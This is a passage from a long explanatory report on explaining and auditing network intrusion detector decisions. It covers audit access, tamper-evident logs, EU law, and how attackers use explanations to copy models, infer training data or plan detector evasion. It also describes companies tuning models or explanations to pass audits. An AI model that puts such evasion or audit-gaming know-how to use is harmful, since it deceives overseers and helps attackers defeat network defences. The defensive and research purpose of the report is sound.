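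Suppose the provider's model blocks small businesses more readily than large ones, but the provider mentions only TCP and SYN flags. To expose this, someone must find two flows that match in every feature the provider admits to using but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find by training 30 neural networks on the credit-risk dataset and swapping features such as age between applicants. Changing one of four sensitive features altered between 0.27% and 2.27% of decisions on average, depending on the feature, and changing all four altered 4.25%.

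If each pair has a probability $p$ of exposing the inconsistency, the number of pairs needed to find one with probability $c$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 99% chance, this gives about 106 pairs when all four features change and about 1,700 for the hardest single feature. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to a 99.9% chance.

Finding no such pair wouldn't prove the company is honest, and a company can limit how many queries each customer sends. On a network, thousands of test flows full of SYN flags would also look like an attack, and the bakery can't easily pretend to be a large business.

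Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses whether a group could use this pooled data to check that each explanation agrees with the model's decisions on similar cases. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest share of all cases that any one explanation covers. If that share is one flow in a million, the group needs at least on the order of a million flows.

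The share can be far smaller. In one constructed example with $d$ features, a reasonably accurate linear explanation covered at most $3^{1-d}$ of the cases, which is less than one in a billion for 20 features. Tables with few features may be easier to audit, and the analysis doesn't cover SHAP. But the group in this analysis also can't choose which cases it sees, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could solve the problem.

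### How much access does an auditor need?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs. Training data or training code can't establish how a model behaves, because the same data or code can produce models that behave very differently. Queries test the model the company actually uses, reveal little about its trade secrets, and work on any type of model.

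Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. White-box access lets the auditor use gradients to search for failures more efficiently. Casper and colleagues also recommend access to documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. The two papers partly agree, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

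| Access | What it could settle for the bakery | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: submit flows and see scores | Whether the stored flow scores 0.90, and which changes would lower the score | Whether this is the model from June |
| White-box: also see the model's internal numbers | Whether the model file matches the hash in the record, and where else the model fails | Which policy applied, and who approved the block |
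| Documentary: read code, data, policies, logs and test reports | Whether the provider followed its policy, and whether it knew about similar false alarms | How the model scores a particular flow |

Documents matter most for the bakery's complaint, because the policy and the approvals aren't part of the model. An auditor who understood every number in the model would still miss the 23 unapproved renewals. But the auditor can't confirm from documents alone that the model gave the flow a score of 0.90, so they also need at least black-box access to the June version.

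Giving auditors more access also increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest either an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests without copying the model, or a secure room at the company's offices. Confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing would add legal protection. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such an interface both flexible and secure, and a secure room requires auditors to travel to each company.

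### Proofs that keep the model secret

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a customer verify a company's explanation without seeing the model's internal numbers. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes those numbers without revealing them. For each decision, it supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the customer that the company computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the model.

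LIME's random sampling would normally let a company repeat the calculation until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the company and the customer each contribute a random number, and together these determine the altered copies of the input. The proof covers the model's output for each copy, the weights and the linear fit. To save computation, it shows that the company's answer is close to the best fit instead of solving for the best fit again.

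In tests on neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the company needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof took up 13 KB, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. These networks had only 14 to 23 input features, and LIME used only 300 altered copies. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 3,000 alerts a day would take 75 hours of computing. A provider could reduce the computing by producing proofs only for disputed blocks, as long as it had published the commitment beforehand.

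The method stops a company from inventing a new model for each customer, as the bouncer does. It doesn't make LIME any more faithful, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations. In ExpProof, the customer supplies the input, as in a loan application, but an internet provider calculates the features from packets it recorded itself. The proof would show that the explanation follows from those features, but not that the features describe the bakery's traffic.

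### When several firms hold the evidence

The provider may not have all the records. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence, because models, data, software and people at different firms all contribute to the decision. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing.

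The bakery's provider might rent its detector as a cloud service and pay another firm to staff its SOC. The detector's vendor would then know which model version gave the score, the SOC firm would know whether anyone approved the renewals, and the provider might have only the packets and the firewall's log. If the vendor replaced the model in July and didn't keep the old one, the provider couldn't rerun the decision.

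The provider can prevent much of this through its contracts. It could require the vendor to return the model's version and hash with every score, keep old versions for as long as customers can complain, and cooperate with auditors. Diakopoulos notes that an audit may need access to several companies. The companies should use the same identifier for each decision, because an auditor matching entries by time could easily confuse them during a burst of alerts.

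An advantage of separate records is that no single firm can rewrite them all. If the logs from the vendor, the firewall and the SOC firm agree, several firms would have had to make matching changes to falsify the account.

### How much traffic should the provider keep?

The storage needed depends mainly on which flows the provider records. On a link with 10,000 new flows a second, a 1 KB record of every flow would take up about 860 GB a day, or nearly 160 TB over six months. Records of 3,000 alerts a day would need only about 550 MB over the same period. Even with 1 MB of packets for each alert, the total would be around 550 GB.

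Keeping only the alerts would make it harder to catch a dishonest provider, because the auditor couldn't look for similar flows that the network let through. A random sample of ordinary traffic would help, but it would also include traffic from people who aren't involved in any dispute. Unencrypted packets can reveal what those people read and write, and even encrypted packets show which services they contact.

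*Mandato* reduces this problem by putting hashes of sensitive values in the log, so that the company can disclose the values later if necessary. A plain hash wouldn't hide an older (IPv4) internet address, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses and somebody could hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a secret random number to each address before hashing it.

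Providers can also delete the sensitive data after a fixed period without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the data rather than the encrypted data itself, so the software can erase the data and still keep proof of each decision and its outcome. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that any deletion policy must preserve enough of the chain for auditors to verify it.

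Deletion still has a drawback for the bakery. If the provider erases packets after 90 days, its log will prove in December that it blocked the card terminal on 6 June with a score of 0.90, but nobody will be able to check whether the packets produced that score. The provider could avoid this by telling customers about each block straight away and keeping the packets for any block they dispute.

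## What does the law require network operators to explain?

Several EU laws require network operators to explain some automated decisions to some people, but none requires them to explain every decision. Which law applies depends on who was affected and how badly. A customer who has been blocked is entitled to almost no explanation under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), but may be entitled to much more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law about personal data.

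### When is a network system high-risk?

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. The category relevant to networks is point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to RTR, Austria's telecoms regulator, it covers AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, whose list includes public communications networks, internet exchange points and cloud services. An internet provider's public network therefore counts as critical digital infrastructure, but an ordinary company's office network doesn't.

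It is less clear whether the provider's detector is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined the term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

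Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from its draft guidelines, applies this exclusion to a system that monitors a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The page also excludes systems that optimise a network or predict its load, but it classifies a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk.

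Most network intrusion detection systems are therefore probably not high-risk, but the exclusion is weaker than it looks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and neither the new definition nor the new list of exclusions mentions cybersecurity. The Commission's example is also a system that only alerts people. A detector that blocks traffic automatically could cut off emergency calls by mistake, so someone could argue that its failure endangers health.

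The Commission's examples for electricity are hard to reconcile too. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdown is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check isn't. Many network tools could fit either description.

A developer can also claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk. The developer must document its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them.

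### Why the high-risk duties don't apply yet

As of December 2026, network operators don't yet have to comply with the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them less than a week beforehand because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

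Many older systems will remain exempt even after the starting date. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters for detectors that developers retrain often.

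Some parts of the Act already apply. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* lists the bans on certain practices, the duty to support staff's AI literacy, and transparency rules for certain chatbots and synthetic content. An internet provider may therefore have to tell the bakery that it is chatting with a machine, but the Act doesn't require the provider to explain why it blocked the card payments.

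### What would a high-risk system have to provide?

In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it. The table uses "developer" and "operator" instead, to avoid confusion with the bakery's internet provider. A network operator that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

| Provision | Main duty | Important limit |
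|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The developer makes the system record events automatically | Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum contents |
| Article 13 | The developer tells the operator about accuracy, known risks and how to interpret outputs | The information goes to the operator, not its customers |
| Article 14 | The developer designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | For network systems, nobody has to approve each action |
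| Article 15 | The developer ensures appropriate accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks | The article sets no numerical levels |
| Article 26 | The operator assigns competent people, monitors the system and keeps its logs | The duty to keep logs covers only those under the operator's control |

None of these provisions requires a post-hoc explanation. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore sell a detector without SHAP or LIME if operators could interpret its output well enough in some other way.

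Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as a way to help people read outputs correctly. It also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues found that giving people reasons for a prediction can also lead them to follow it when it is wrong, so an explanation tool might satisfy the requirement on interpretation while making automation bias worse.

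The logs might not be enough for the bakery's auditor either. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list the score, the threshold or the model's version as things to record. The operator has to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If this duty had applied in 2026, the provider could have deleted its log of the 6 June block before the bakery complained in mid-December.

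Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers poisoned training data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the AI Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. A developer has to reconcile Articles 13 and 15, since information that helps an operator interpret a detector could also help an attacker who obtains it.

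The amended Act addresses the problem of evidence spread over several firms. The developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. For an ordinary detector, the operator has to negotiate such terms itself.

### The right to explanation leaves out critical infrastructure

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

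Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and it expressly excludes those under point 2 of Annex III, the category for critical infrastructure. The bakery would therefore have no right under Article 86 if the detector wasn't high-risk, as its provider might argue, or if the bakery proved that the detector was a safety component in critical digital infrastructure.

Article 26 would still give people a weaker right. The operator of any Annex III system that makes or assists decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it, with no exception for critical infrastructure. From December 2027, a customer could therefore learn that a high-risk system had made or assisted a decision about them but have no right under the AI Act to an explanation.

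BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, successfully campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers must always have the right to meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them individually. Article 86 falls well short of this for network customers.

### What the GDPR adds

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to refer above all to the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk.

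Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

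The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit too low. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result.

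Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the bakery's owner, "With no SYN flags, this flow would not have raised an alert" would probably come closer to the standard than a list of 78 attributions. But a single counterfactual may leave out too much to explain the procedure.

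The words "actually applied" also imply that the explanation must be faithful to the model used. A company that explained a substitute model, like the nightclub bouncer in Le Merrer and Trédan's example, would break the rule even if its explanation was clear and plausible. The ruling doesn't endorse SHAP, LIME or any other method. A provider that relies on one would need some evidence that it describes the model correctly.

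### How courts weigh trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A detector's internal numbers and alert threshold could well qualify.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court decided that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected national rules that generally exclude access when it would reveal a trade secret.

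The bakery's owner might then receive a short account of why the provider blocked the flow, while the authority sees the threshold and the model's documentation. This is more useful than having to choose between full disclosure and none, but the authority needs enough technical skill to check the information withheld from the owner.

The case concerned credit scoring, so the Court didn't have to consider explanations that could help someone attack a network. An operator might have reason to hide a threshold from attackers even if competitors would have no use for it. The GDPR lets national laws restrict people's rights for purposes such as preventing crime, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. An internet provider couldn't create such a restriction in its own terms of service.

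### When would a block count as an automated decision?

Several conditions have to hold before a blocked customer can use these rules:

- The customer is a living person. A sole trader who owns a bakery qualifies, but a bakery that is a limited company doesn't.
- The decision uses personal data. The Court ruled in 2016 that a changing internet address can be personal data if its holder has a legal way to identify the person behind it. An internet provider can usually match an address to a subscriber.
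- Nobody has a meaningful say in the decision. Approving every block without looking at it probably wouldn't count as human involvement.
- The block has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The last condition is the least certain for networks. A block that lasts two seconds almost certainly does not meet it. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, so a system that permanently disconnects a household would probably meet it. The four hours without card payments are a less clear case. Losing a Saturday afternoon's takings might be significant to a sole trader, but a provider could reply that the block was temporary and that customers could still pay in cash.

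A vendor may share the responsibility. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores flows for the bakery's provider might have to explain the score if the other conditions hold.

People who don't meet the last two conditions can still ask for a copy of their personal data, which they should normally receive within a month. For the bakery's owner, this might include connection records and the score attached to them. It might not include the model or the threshold, but an auditor could use it as a starting point.

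In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill, so these rules may change further.

### What if the customer is a company?

The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 protects business customers as well as private ones. Internet providers may block traffic only when, and for as long as, it is necessary to comply with the law, protect the security of the network or its users' devices, or deal with congestion. Contracts must describe how traffic management could affect the service, and providers must have a simple complaints procedure. National regulators can also require a provider to justify its traffic management.

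This regulation is probably the most useful EU law for an incorporated bakery. The provider would have to defend the block, and after 23 renewals that nobody approved, it would struggle to prove that four hours were necessary. The regulation doesn't give the bakery a right to learn which features raised the score, but that matters less to the bakery than making the provider defend the block.

### Incident reports and statements of reasons

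NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators in important sectors to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must include the likely root cause. Member states write these rules into national law. Bayern Innovativ points out that the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect the rules.

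If a faulty update made a detector block payments for half a city, the loss of service could be a reportable incident even though nobody had broken in. The report would explain what went wrong with the system, as Cloudflare's account did in November 2025, but it would go to the authorities. Operators must also tell affected customers about the incident where appropriate, but they don't have to explain each blocked connection. A block that affects one bakery would almost never be significant enough to report.

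The Digital Services Act is much more specific. When a hosting service removes a customer's content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 normally requires it to send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and how to challenge it.

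This would help the bakery if a hosting company suspended its website because a scanner had found malware there. It wouldn't help with the card payments, because the Act treats an internet provider that only transmits traffic as a "mere conduit", and Article 17 covers only services that store customers' information.

### A British contrast and an American guideline

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless one of the three exceptions applies, while the new British rules generally permit them unless they involve sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British provider can therefore automate a block more freely than an EU provider,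 but it must still give a sole trader many of the same safeguards afterwards.

Operators can also follow voluntary guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
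3. **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works.
4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

These principles separate qualities that the laws tend not to distinguish. SnortML's standard message arguably gives a reason for an alert, but it doesn't help an analyst much. Some of the sentences in ExAI5G are clear and may seem meaningful, but they are inaccurate because they reverse a feature's effect. The fourth principle would have mattered for nPrintML, which did badly on a network unlike the one it was trained on. NIST doesn't set a threshold for meeting any of the principles, and an operator who ignores them doesn't thereby give anyone the right to demand an explanation.

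### Who is owed what in three cases

The table applies the EU rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Case | Affected person or customer | Operator's staff | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's detector raises an alert about an employee's laptop, and an analyst investigates | General information about the monitoring, and a copy of their personal data on request | No specific right to an explanation of the alert | A NIS2 report if the company is covered and the incident is significant |
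| An internet provider's system cuts off a customer | For a person, an explanation and usually human review if the block is significant enough; for any customer, contract information and a complaints procedure | No specific right to an explanation of the score | Justification of the traffic management if the regulator asks; a NIS2 report if the disruption is severe |
| A controller divides capacity among phones in a mobile network | General information about traffic management, but normally no explanation of a single decision | No specific right to an explanation of the controller's choices | The same as for the internet provider |

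The first case changes if the company uses the software to judge its staff. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could be high-risk, even though a plain intrusion detector isn't. From December 2027, the company would have to tell its workers about such a tool before using it. Article 86 would also apply, because its exception covers only critical infrastructure. An employee who lost their job because of the score could ask what role the score played in the decision, even if a manager made the final call.

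In the second case, the customer's legal form matters more than it probably should. Two bakeries could lose card payments because of the same faulty model, but only one run by a sole trader could ask for an explanation under the GDPR. An incorporated bakery would have to argue that the block was unnecessary or broke its contract.

The law requires the least individual explanation for the mobile controller, even though it affects the most people. A slightly slower connection is unlikely to count as a significant effect, and the Commission's draft guidelines don't treat network optimisation as high-risk. The controller could become high-risk if it also determined whether emergency calls got through, because its failure might then endanger health. In that case, the staff who run it would gain the protections of Articles 13 and 14 from December 2027, unless the older-system exemption applied,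 but callers wouldn't have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

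## Do explanations help attackers?

Attackers can falsify explanations, but accurate explanations may also help them. An explanation can reveal how the model decides, whose traffic it learned from, and which changes to a flow would reverse the decision.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. They argue that researchers should measure only what the explanation adds:

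$$\Delta=M(\text{outputs and explanations})-M(\text{outputs only})$$

$M$ is the attack's success, with the same number of queries and the same background knowledge in both cases. Many of the 25 studies also changed the attack itself, so their results overstate or obscure what the explanations contributed.

### Copying the model

Someone with a good copy of a detector can look for its weaknesses without sending anything to the real network. If the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features, its gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals nearly the whole model.

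*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measured how much gradients help in copying neural networks that classify images. It compared copies trained only on the original model's outputs with copies trained on both its outputs and its gradients.

| Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
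| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two larger networks, colour photographs | About a tenth as many | – |

The attacker in these tests could choose the inputs, received the complete gradient for each query, knew the type of model and had 10,000 suitable images. Gradients still helped without suitable images. When the inputs were random noise, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the digit network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

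Counterfactuals can also help attackers because they show where the model's decision changes. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that copies models of census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Another attack could recover some decision trees exactly. This matters for network security because many detectors consist of trees, but most of the evidence comes from images and general-purpose tables. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and listed time series among the kinds of data that researchers had not tested extensively.

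### Whose traffic did the model learn from?

An explanation may reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker could then learn that the provider had recorded a certain company's traffic, or a malware author could learn that defenders already have a sample.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested on six datasets whether an attacker can use explanations to tell which records a model was trained on. Half of the records the attacker submitted came from the training data, and the attacker used the explanations to guess which ones. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the examples a model has seen, so the gradients at those examples tend to be smaller.

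The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on two tables with fewer than 130 features and was ineffective on images. In tests with artificial data, gradients had almost no link to membership below about 100 features but did have one between 1,000 and 10,000. If traffic behaves similarly, the 78 features of CIC-IDS-2017 carry little risk, while nPrintML's 4,480 carry much more. The number of features at which the risk appears also depends on the size of the model.

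Combining explanations with the model's scores worked no better than using the best single source. An explanation therefore helps an attacker most when the service would otherwise return only a label such as "blocked".

Explanations that show similar past examples are a more obvious risk. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed liked them, but if the examples come from the training data, the explanation reveals that data directly. When a dataset had many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of it from such explanations, and unusual records were especially exposed. Examples that are harmless inside a SOC could reveal one customer's traffic to another customer.

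A more recent paper, *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations can leak information about training images too. It measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images as training images. With LIME explanations of a model trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker identified 10.26% of the training images, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

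That attacker had unusual advantages, including access to part of the real training data. Without that access, the figure for LIME fell to 4.6%. The attacker also prepared using non-training images that differed in kind from the training images. When the two sets were alike, the attack identified only 0.37%, so the higher figures may partly reflect differences between the images rather than memorization by the model.

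Explanations can also leak the input they describe, even if the model never trained on it. Oksuz and colleagues report that attackers have reconstructed people's private data from its SHAP values, after using their own queries to learn how SHAP values relate to inputs. A provider that deletes packets after 90 days but keeps their SHAP values may therefore still hold some of the information it meant to erase.

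### Which changes would get an attack through?

Network researchers have used explanations to plan evasion. *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* presents a method for identifying the features a detector relies on and changing them in real traffic rather than only in tabular data. Okada, Jmila and colleagues extended the work to attackers with only black-box access in *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*. GRIFIN, the project that hosted the research, reported in its announcement *Article published in the International Journal of Information Security* (2025) that the attack was effective across several detectors and datasets.

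Such an attacker doesn't have to wait for the operator to explain anything, because LIME and the general form of SHAP need only scores.

Changing a feature helps an attacker only if the traffic still works as an attack. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, point out that dependencies between features make network data hard to manipulate. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebuild their altered flows as packets, so nobody knows how many of the flows that obeyed protocol rules and evaded the detector would have worked as attacks.

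How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on which feature it names. "With no SYN flags, this flow would not have raised an alert" is almost useless to someone running a SYN flood, because the attack consists of SYN packets. An explanation that names TTL is far more useful, since the sender can change the TTL without affecting the attack. Accurate explanations therefore make evasion easiest for detectors that rely on shortcuts such as TTL, which are also the detectors that most need an outside check.

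### Is secrecy a good defence?

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shokri and colleagues follow it by assuming the attacker knows the model's architecture and training settings. They call copying a model "unavoidable" as long as people can access it.

Milli and colleagues show that withholding gradients only slows an attacker down. An attacker who can see precise scores can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time. For 78 numerical features, this takes 79 ordinary queries instead of one request for an explanation.

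An attacker can also practise on a different model. *NetGuise* (2026), which aims to help people get past censorship, uses a stand-in model to design altered traffic, then tests that traffic against four separately trained classifiers. It also measures whether the traffic remains valid and how much overhead the changes add. Keeping the real classifier's explanations secret does little against this approach, because the attacker doesn't need them.

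Attackers on a live network often see much less than a detector's score. They may notice that a connection failed, but if the detector only raises alerts, they see no response at all. Each flow they send to test the detector also gives the defender another chance to notice them. If an explanation lets them learn from ten test flows what would otherwise take 1,000, the defender loses most of those chances.

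Defenders benefit from explanations too, for example when they look for shortcuts or choose new training data. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) trains a detector for smart devices to recognise altered traffic by its SHAP values. These uses justify giving explanations to designers and auditors, but none requires sending a customer 78 attributions. Withholding explanations from customers is a reasonable way to gain time, provided somebody uses that time to look for and repair weaknesses.

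### What protection costs

A provider could give coarser explanations by choosing one of eight standard reasons, such as "unusually many connection requests", instead of listing every attribution. That choice reveals at most three bits of information, while 78 attributions to two decimal places could reveal up to about 600. The bakery would still learn what to look for in its card terminal, but it wouldn't learn how much each feature contributed, and the real reason might not be among the eight.

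**Noise.** Suppose the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each attribution. The values for TCP and the SYN flags are 0.50 and 0.30, so a customer who receives one explanation has about an 8% chance of seeing them in the wrong order. An attacker who can get $n$ explanations of the same flow, each with fresh noise, can average them:

$$\text{remaining noise}=\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

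After 25 requests it is only 0.02. The noise would mostly harm honest readers unless the provider returned the same noisy answer each time, and even then an attacker could submit slightly different flows.

Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave practically no protection against copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test in which altering the explanations changed the stolen copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

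Defenses against revealing training data look more promising. Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted the settings of some explanation methods. For others, they capped large attributions, removed small ones and added noise. They compared these defenses with differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit each record's influence. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Training images identified by default | After changing the explanations | After private training | Change in sensitivity after changing the explanations |
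|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% | −3.72% |
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.97% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% | +0.35% |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.06% | +0.07% |

Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers treat an increase as a loss of quality, and by that measure protection caused almost no loss. But sensitivity doesn't measure how much faithfulness the explanations lost, because an explanation that was identical for every image would have zero sensitivity and give the reader no information. For one gradient method on road signs, removing small attributions cut the leak from 5.48% to zero but more than doubled sensitivity. Adding noise alone cut the leak to 0.13% and lowered sensitivity by 88%, which would count as a large improvement in quality by the researchers' measure.

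Private training reduced the CIFAR-10 model's performance by 10%, which for a network detector could mean more missed attacks and false alerts. It also doesn't prevent copying. Differential privacy limits the share of training records an attacker can identify to roughly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-accusation rate. With the chosen setting of $\varepsilon=8$ and a rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 298%, which is meaningless because the share can't exceed 100%. The measured protection may be real, but the formal guarantee doesn't establish it.

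A cap on explanations per customer slows copying of the model, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Oksuz and colleagues note that attacks that need few queries can look like ordinary use. A strict limit would also obstruct direct tests like those Bilodeau and colleagues propose, so an auditor would need an exemption.

A provider can delay an explanation until it has retrained the detector. The explanation then describes a model no longer in use, so an attacker gains less from it unless the new model relies on the same features. The delay also gives the provider time to repair a shortcut before describing it. But the bakery needs to restore its payments that afternoon, and an explanation a month later can't help it do that. The provider could give a short reason immediately and the details later. None of the experiments above measured how much protection a delay gives.

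Nadeem and colleagues observe that users and adversaries read explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions, so providers have to restrict who sees them and give different readers different levels of detail. This requires access controls, encryption and records of who opened each explanation, since an attacker who steals an analyst's password can see the analyst's version.

### One block, explained three times

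The bakery was blocked on 6 June, when the flow scored 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80. The provider could explain this block at three levels of detail.

| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader can check | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | "From 14:02 to 18:02 we blocked your card terminal's connections to the payment service because it sent unusually many connection requests. You can contest this." | Whether the times are right, and whether the terminal was repeatedly trying to reconnect | That the provider detected the traffic and that many connection requests can lead to a block |
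| SOC analyst | The score, threshold, SHAP values and packets, plus the terminal's recent history | Whether the traffic fits an attack or a faulty terminal, and whether to lift the block | How far the score was above the threshold, and which features raised it |
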